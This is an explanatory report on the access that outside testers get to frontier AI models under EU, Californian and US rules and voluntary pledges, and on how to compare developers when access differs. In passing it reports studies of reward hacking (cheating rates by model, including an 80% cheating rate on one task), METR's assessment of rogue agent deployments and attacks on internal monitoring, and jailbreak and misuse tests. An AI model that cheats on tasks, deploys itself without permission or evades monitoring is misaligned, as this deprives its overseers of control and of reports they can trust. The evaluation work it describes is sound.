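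METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how unreleased models can change a result. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Including the internal models made that explanation less convincing and raised the estimated rate of improvement from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic let METR publish this analysis. Transluce is studying alignment, not the pace of progress, but it couldn't publish a finding that OpenAI's internal models misbehave more than the released ones. A reader who compared the two companies' public reports could then mistake a difference in publication terms for a difference between their models.

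## What access do laws and standards require?

Most of the access described so far depends on contracts that developers were free to refuse. As of December 2026, binding law adds little. The EU's AI Act lets a regulator demand access to a model, and California makes developers disclose to what extent outsiders tested a model. The most detailed access terms are in a voluntary European code. The US government relies on voluntary testing and a pledge, and a bill with much stronger terms is pending in Congress.

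### The EU's Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can show that they do this by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that don't sign the Code must show it by other means, and the Code's access terms don't bind them. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

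The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, and to give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Adequate access can include activations, gradients, raw outputs, chains of thought, and the version of the model with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Developers must provide these "as appropriate", which the Chapter defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. They can therefore withhold access that a test doesn't need, but they can't withhold needed access because it is inconvenient to provide.

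The Chapter gives a helpful-only model, "if it exists", as an example of the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that has never made one can offer its release version with the filters off. Two developers could therefore both comply while giving the same tester versions with very different refusal rates.

The 20-business-day expectation, which is longer than most outside testers have had, is also an example rather than a fixed minimum. The Chapter calls that period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time.

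Developers must also supply computing and engineering support, partly to find "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited". The AI Office should therefore receive much the same two results that Bowen and colleagues wanted developers to publish.

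Signatories can skip outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has completed the assessment process or was on the market before the Chapter came out. The new model must score no higher, apart from negligible or minor differences, on quick benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question. The general-ability condition matters for filtered models such as Fable 5.1, whose public cyber scores were no better than those of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 is much better at general work, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

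The second case is when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office. Developers could plausibly use this exception often, because so few specialist evaluators are available. Evaluators who need confidential information count as qualified only if they agree to protect it.

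### Access and publication after release

After release, signatories to the Code must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted users don't promise evaluators this access. Anthropic has signed the Code but requires outside evaluations to run with the blocking classifiers on, which seems hard to reconcile with these terms unless Anthropic makes exceptions.

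Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, as long as evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data or endanger the public. This promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it seems to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted, not every customer.

A developer can't "delay or block publication for more than 30 business days" except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The Chapter sets no such limit for tests done before release. Developers pass available outside reports to the AI Office, but existing confidentiality agreements still apply, including any that let a developer redact a report.

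The rules on private test questions also differ before and after release. Before release, developers need "express permission" to store or analyse an evaluator's prompts and outputs. After release, they can do so to assess and reduce systemic risk, but they need permission to train on the data. A 30-day retention rule like Anthropic's could therefore comply after release, but would need the evaluator's consent before release. ARC Prize's puzzles probably get neither protection, because they don't test for a systemic risk.

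### The AI Office's own powers

The AI Office can evaluate models itself, including those of companies that haven't signed the Code. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can use this power to check a developer's compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

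The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, including requests for access. For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Article 92 doesn't specify how long access lasts or require the Commission to publish its results. Independent testers can't invoke it unless the Commission appoints them.

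### Disclosure in California, voluntary testing in Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require them to hire evaluators or give evaluators a minimum level of access, so a developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company tested its model.

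The federal arrangements are voluntary for developers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to design a framework for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using classified benchmarks. The developer can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before trusted partners receive the model.

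The US order's access period is a maximum, whereas the EU's 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is meant as a minimum for most tests. A developer that gave the US government three days would still comply with the order. The order doesn't specify a version without safeguards, and it provides for nondisclosure requirements. It states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

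The government can also get such versions through CAISI's testing agreements. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements that gave access before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those earlier agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

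Outsiders can't read the order's testing framework either. The White House reviewed it with developers on 4 August but has no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers complained, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises secrecy at the NSA, which both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, because they don't depend on developers' money. It also recommends public criteria for trusted partners. The research centres could check the NSA's method, but the public still wouldn't see classified results.

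### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company pledged to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether its internal controls were working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor could do this from documents and interviews without querying a model, so the pledge doesn't guarantee the kind of evaluation that METR or UK AISI carries out.

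The government announced no means of enforcing the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the committees could easily meet before the auditors have found anything.

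### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest access terms in the United States are still only a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that a bipartisan group introduced the bill containing them on 23 July 2026. By early September, it had only been referred to two House committees. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

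The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. This review would include models that the developer uses only internally.

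The verifier would get "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. The bill doesn't mention helpful-only models, so a verifier would have to argue that it needs one. Developers could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to report any material limits on its access. At least every six months, it would also have to send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first.

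The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. It could redact trade secrets, among other things, so Anthropic might still have been able to withhold much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment. But the developer would have to describe and justify the redactions in the public version. If an attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, a Commerce Department official could check it against the full text. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

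Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules wouldn't be due until the end of June, and the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable licence was issued. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently might not be covered. The bill would also restrict state laws on the same subject. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of them.

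### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the September letter on embedded evaluators, also has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Evaluators can use it to negotiate with developers or to explain where a test fell short of the standard, but it doesn't require developers to give anyone access.

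Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what a tester can see. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. AAL-4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

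Current industry practice gives developers more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum says its members choose when to involve assessors and how deeply. It also acknowledges that results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for capability tests.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | Form and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | AI Office or its appointed experts | APIs, other technical means, source code; no set period | Not required |
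| EU Code, before release | Voluntary to sign | Evaluators chosen by the developer | Fewest safeguards and internals, as appropriate; usually 20 business days or more | Subject to existing contracts |
| EU Code, after release | Voluntary to sign | Evaluators who meet the developer's criteria | Best public version, its chain of thought, and the version with fewest safeguards; no set period | Delay of up to 30 business days, with exceptions |
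| SB 53 | Binding | Nobody | None required | Developer reports third parties' involvement |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | US government | Covered models; up to 30 days | Nondisclosure terms |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Each company's auditor | No model access specified | No publication rule announced |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Bill | Licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems; ongoing | Redacted report within 30 days |

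### One tester, several developers

None of these instruments guarantees a tester the same access to every developer's model. Under the Code, each signatory chooses its own evaluators before release and sets its own criteria for selecting them after release. If four developers each independently accepted half of the qualified applicants, only one applicant in sixteen would be accepted by all four. Well-known organisations such as METR would be accepted more often, but they could still receive a helpful-only model from one company and a model with its filters off from another. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, and these verifiers could use different methods.

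Government testers come closer, because one institution can test several companies' models. CAISI has voluntary agreements with at least five companies. The AI Office has the legal power to request the same kind of access from every developer covered by the AI Act, but only for the purposes in Article 92.

The AI Office can at least find out how unequal the access was, because signatories must describe to it the access and resources they gave their own testers and outside evaluators. The summaries signatories publish don't have to include this information, so the public may learn it only if the evaluators are free to disclose it.

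## How can developers be compared when access differs?

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions through their public endpoints. Model A answers 55 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and its filters block the other 40. Model B answers all 100 and gets 80 right. Model A could score anywhere from 55% to 95% without the filters, so the tester can't say which model is more capable.

Model A would beat Model B if it got more than 25 of the 40 intercepted questions (62.5%) right. This is plausible because it was right on 92% of the questions it answered, though the intercepted ones may be harder.

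The tester can still say that Model A's customers get fewer correct answers than Model B's, 55 compared with 80, at least on questions like these and with fallback off. A company choosing between the two services may not need to know more.

The bounds also show which rankings a test could establish. A system that intercepts 40% of the questions can't score above 60%, so no result could have shown that Model A's weights were better than Model B's, though a score below 40% would have shown that they were worse. If a third model, Model C, gets 50 questions right and has two intercepted, its range is 50% to 52%, so it ranks below both of the others whatever the missing answers would have been. The tester can publish a ranking that puts Model C last and leaves the order of Models A and B open.

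If filters intercept some of both models' answers, the uncertainties add together. If they intercept 20% of one model's answers and 15% of the other's, the range for the difference between the models is 35 percentage points wide, before allowing for sampling error.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests. The models are long out of date, but anyone comparing developers still faces the same difficulties.

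The Claude models did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The companies had relaxed the safeguards outside the models, so this result mainly compares the models' training. Someone attacking the ordinary products would also have had to get past any filters the company normally used.

Similar access didn't make the tests equally hard for every model. In one test, a user tries to talk the model into violating its system prompt. OpenAI's red-teamers had developed these conversations against particular models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to the others. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI expected because the attacks targeted its own models. Attacks developed against Claude could have produced the opposite ranking. VentureBeat also reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't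 work with the API that Anthropic's tools support best.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because of the differences in access and its familiarity with its own models. It also warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

The refusals in OpenAI's hallucination tests need different treatment from a filter's blocks. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which OpenAI took as a sign that they could detect their own uncertainty. A tester who excluded these refusals would remove part of the behaviour the test measures. But combining them with the answers in one score can also mislead. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 right and 20 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The first model makes half as many mistakes, but two-thirds of its answers are wrong,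 compared with 40% of the second model's. Readers need the number of refusals, right answers and wrong answers to decide which model suits them.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. OpenAI would have needed a new agreement to repeat its tests under the same conditions.

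### METR's report on four companies

METR had much deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make one very hard to shut down.

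METR applied this conclusion to the companies' agents as a group and did not rank the companies. It let them redact or anonymise their non-public information, and it made "efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between them. Some findings are still about a named model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions one very hard programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. But METR didn't say whether it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

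Many of the named findings concern Anthropic, partly because it let a METR employee attack its internal monitoring for three weeks. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that Anthropic is unusually vulnerable. Suppose two companies each have 20 flaws in their monitoring, but only one lets in a tester, who finds ten. The public record then shows ten flaws at the more open company and none at the other.

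OpenAI has since allowed a similar exercise. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had also found new vulnerabilities. Comparing the number of flaws found would still be unfair, because the Anthropic exercise had one tester rather than two, took place about seven months earlier, and covered only some of the company's systems. The two exercises do show that outsiders could find flaws in both companies' monitoring within three weeks.

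Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw from METR's four-company exercise without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In return, it got four competitors to take part, and none of them could veto the final report. That was probably a good trade-off for a first attempt, but it leaves a company with worse practices than the others under little public pressure to improve them.

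METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report name the company, but readers have no equivalent review of a competitor to compare them with.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It also withheld which result belonged to which product, labelling them Platform A to Platform D. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each produced a feasible plan for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours. Even with the names, readers couldn't fully rank the four, because GAO randomly gave each platform only one of the two scenarios.

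However, GAO could show that all four sets of safeguards can fail without a fair comparison, since one verified failure of each is enough. Covert testing through the public service suits this claim well because the developers couldn't treat the testers differently from other users.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, ranks named models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

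OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is less certain than the gap between them and Grok 4.7.

The tracker's front page marks each model's weights as open or closed, but it doesn't list the endpoint used for each score or show whether the developer's filters were on. Gray Swan says it tests model releases, so the scores don't necessarily describe the companies' internal models.

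For reward hacking, the missing detail probably matters little, because the test uses ordinary tasks. If another model took over in 5% of Fable 5.2's runs, the bounds on the cheating rate of Fable 5.2's own weights would be 0% and 9.1%. At the upper bound, Fable 5.2 would rank below Gemini 4 Neon. It could be level with Grok 4.7 only if another model took over in at least 46.8% of the runs, which is hard to believe for ordinary tasks.

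The endpoint matters far more for Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical misuse. Single attack attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures describe the services if the filters were on, but only the models' refusal training if they were off. Readers need to know which was the case to judge whose product is harder to misuse.

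Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal mentions both facts, which readers of a ranking should know.

### Downloadable models beside closed ones

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is much clearer about access. It introduces an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models at their developers' own endpoints and runs downloadable models locally, without safety classifiers. The company says this simulates what a "motivated actor" could do with each model.

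Although access is unequal, the comparison is fair for measuring how easily each model can be misused. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters, while a customer of a closed service can't. Artificial Analysis therefore tests each model as an attacker could use it, rather than giving testers the same access to every model. A low score for a downloadable model shows that it is easy to misuse, but not that its developer did a worse job of refusal training, because the closed models were tested with their filters on. The score may also understate how well the same model resists misuse when a business runs it through a host that adds its own filters.

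The set-up may still be generous to downloadable models, because a motivated attacker could also train them to stop refusing.

In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) compared the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, with those of closed American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on hardware it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

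CAISI combined results from many benchmarks with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then fits the abilities and difficulties to the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best released American models.

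Refusals probably did not create this gap. Any refusals by the American models would have lowered their scores and narrowed the measured gap. Refusals by DeepSeek would have widened it, but an earlier DeepSeek model refused very few of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts.

The choice of benchmarks had a large effect. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included private ones, on which V4 Pro did worse. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a private software test, compared with 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond. Even with perfect access to both models, a tester could have found a small or large gap depending on the benchmarks chosen.

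UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government test from July, shows a clearer imbalance in access. The two institutes disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full abilities, but tested Kimi K3 with its own safeguards in place. Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights, and the hosting set-up limited which tests the institutes could run.

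| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, tasks on which the model gained full control of code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network attack, completed attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

This comparison of capability is reasonably fair, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. The completed attempts are weak evidence by themselves, because two equally able models would produce a split at least as uneven as 1 in 10 against 6 in 10 about one time in 17. The ExploitBench results are much stronger evidence.

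The results don't show which model would give an ordinary criminal more help. The public versions of the American models have the safeguards that the institutes disabled, and such safeguards can limit a public model to the performance of its weaker fallback, as they did with Fable 5.1. Kimi K3 could therefore be much less capable than the American models and still be more useful to an attacker who can't get past their filters. The institutes would have to repeat the tests on the public American services to find out.

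Testers also get different information about downloadable and closed models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models as having "no company involvement". Anyone with a downloadable model's weights can inspect its internals, train it further and repeat the tests years later. But without the company's help, they can't ask how the company trained the model or test what it hasn't released. A partner of a closed developer may get that information without seeing the weights.

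### When the public endpoint is the right thing to test

Public access is best for testing claims about safeguards, everyday behaviour and what customers receive. Testing a version with fewer safeguards would give misleading results for these claims, even though that version is harder to get.

For example, *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study in which Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user was clearly in distress. If a developer's filters would have stopped such an answer, testing without those filters would make the service look more dangerous than it is.

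Even the public endpoint can differ from the product people use, as it did when Anthropic rewrote the system prompt of its app. Testers who want to compare what the public experiences should test the apps or use the apps' system prompts.

Testers comparing public services also need to test them at about the same time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of refusals in biology. Between 6 October and 5 November, most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A tester who measured that model in October and a rival in November could have misjudged the gap between them by 20 points.

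The public endpoint is the wrong thing to test when a claim is about the most that a determined or privileged user could get, such as an attacker who bypasses the filters, a vetted partner or one of the developer's own staff. A high score on the public endpoint can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but the model may still have that ability if the score is low.

### Which access does each claim need?

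| Claim | Least access that can support it | What testers must keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| A's customers get more correct answers than B's | Public endpoint | Tasks, dates and rules for fallback |
| A refuses more harmless requests than B | Public endpoint | Prompts, system prompt and definition of a refusal |
| A's safeguards can fail | Public endpoint and permission to attack it | Nothing; one verified failure is enough |
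| A's safeguards are harder to break than B's | Public endpoint and permission to attack it | Attackers' skill, time and number of attempts |
| A's weights are more capable than B's | Public endpoint if the ranges don't overlap; otherwise versions without filters or refusals | Tools, budget and effort spent on elicitation |
| A thief would gain more from A's weights than from B's | Helpful-only versions, ideally with fine-tuning | Training data, methods and computing |
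| A behaves well only because it suspects a test | Chain of thought, and preferably activations | Scenarios and methods of detecting suspicion |
| A's training taught it to hide bad behaviour | Earlier checkpoints and training records | Standard for judging the records |
| A's developer runs more risk in its internal use of AI than B's | Internal models, logs and staff | Scope, time and right to publish |

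The table gives minimums, and some claims near the bottom have no settled method yet.

To compare internal risk across developers, an evaluator must work inside more than one company. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than most to compare them. But its OpenAI pilot covers a single training run, so its first findings there may not be comparable with its work at Anthropic.

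### How to report an unequal comparison

Testers should compare models within one access tier, so that readers don't mistake a difference in safeguards for a difference in ability. If testers have a helpful-only version of one model but only the public version of another, they can compare the two public versions and report the helpful-only result separately.

Results from different levels of access can sometimes be compared if the model with worse access still scores higher. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly through its public endpoint, with another 5% intercepted, and its rival answers 80% correctly with all filters and refusals removed. The public model would have scored between 90% and 95% if no questions had been intercepted, so its weights did better on this test. The tester should still check that the rival had equally good tools and prompts.

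Every comparison should give separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers, refusals by the model, blocks by a filter and answers from a fallback model. If the endpoint doesn't show whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it, the tester should say so and give the combined count. Readers can then calculate the strict score, the blended score and the bounds themselves. A ranking by capability should treat models as tied if their ranges overlap.

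A tester doesn't need to rerun the whole test to break such a tie. Model A's developer would only have to provide a version without filters for the 40 intercepted questions. If Model A got 30 of them right, it would have 85 correct answers and move ahead of Model B, though a five-point lead on 100 questions could easily be due to chance. If the developer ran those questions itself, the tester should label that part of the result as the developer's own.

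A comparison should list the terms of access beside each score, including who chose the version, who paid, whether the developer could edit or withhold results, and whether it could leave the comparison without notice. If a developer refuses to take part, its row should record the refusal, because readers may otherwise assume that nobody asked. An entry for Model A could read: "55% correct, 5% wrong, 40% blocked by filters; range for the weights 55–95%; public endpoint, fallback off, 1–3 December 2026; tester paid; no developer review."
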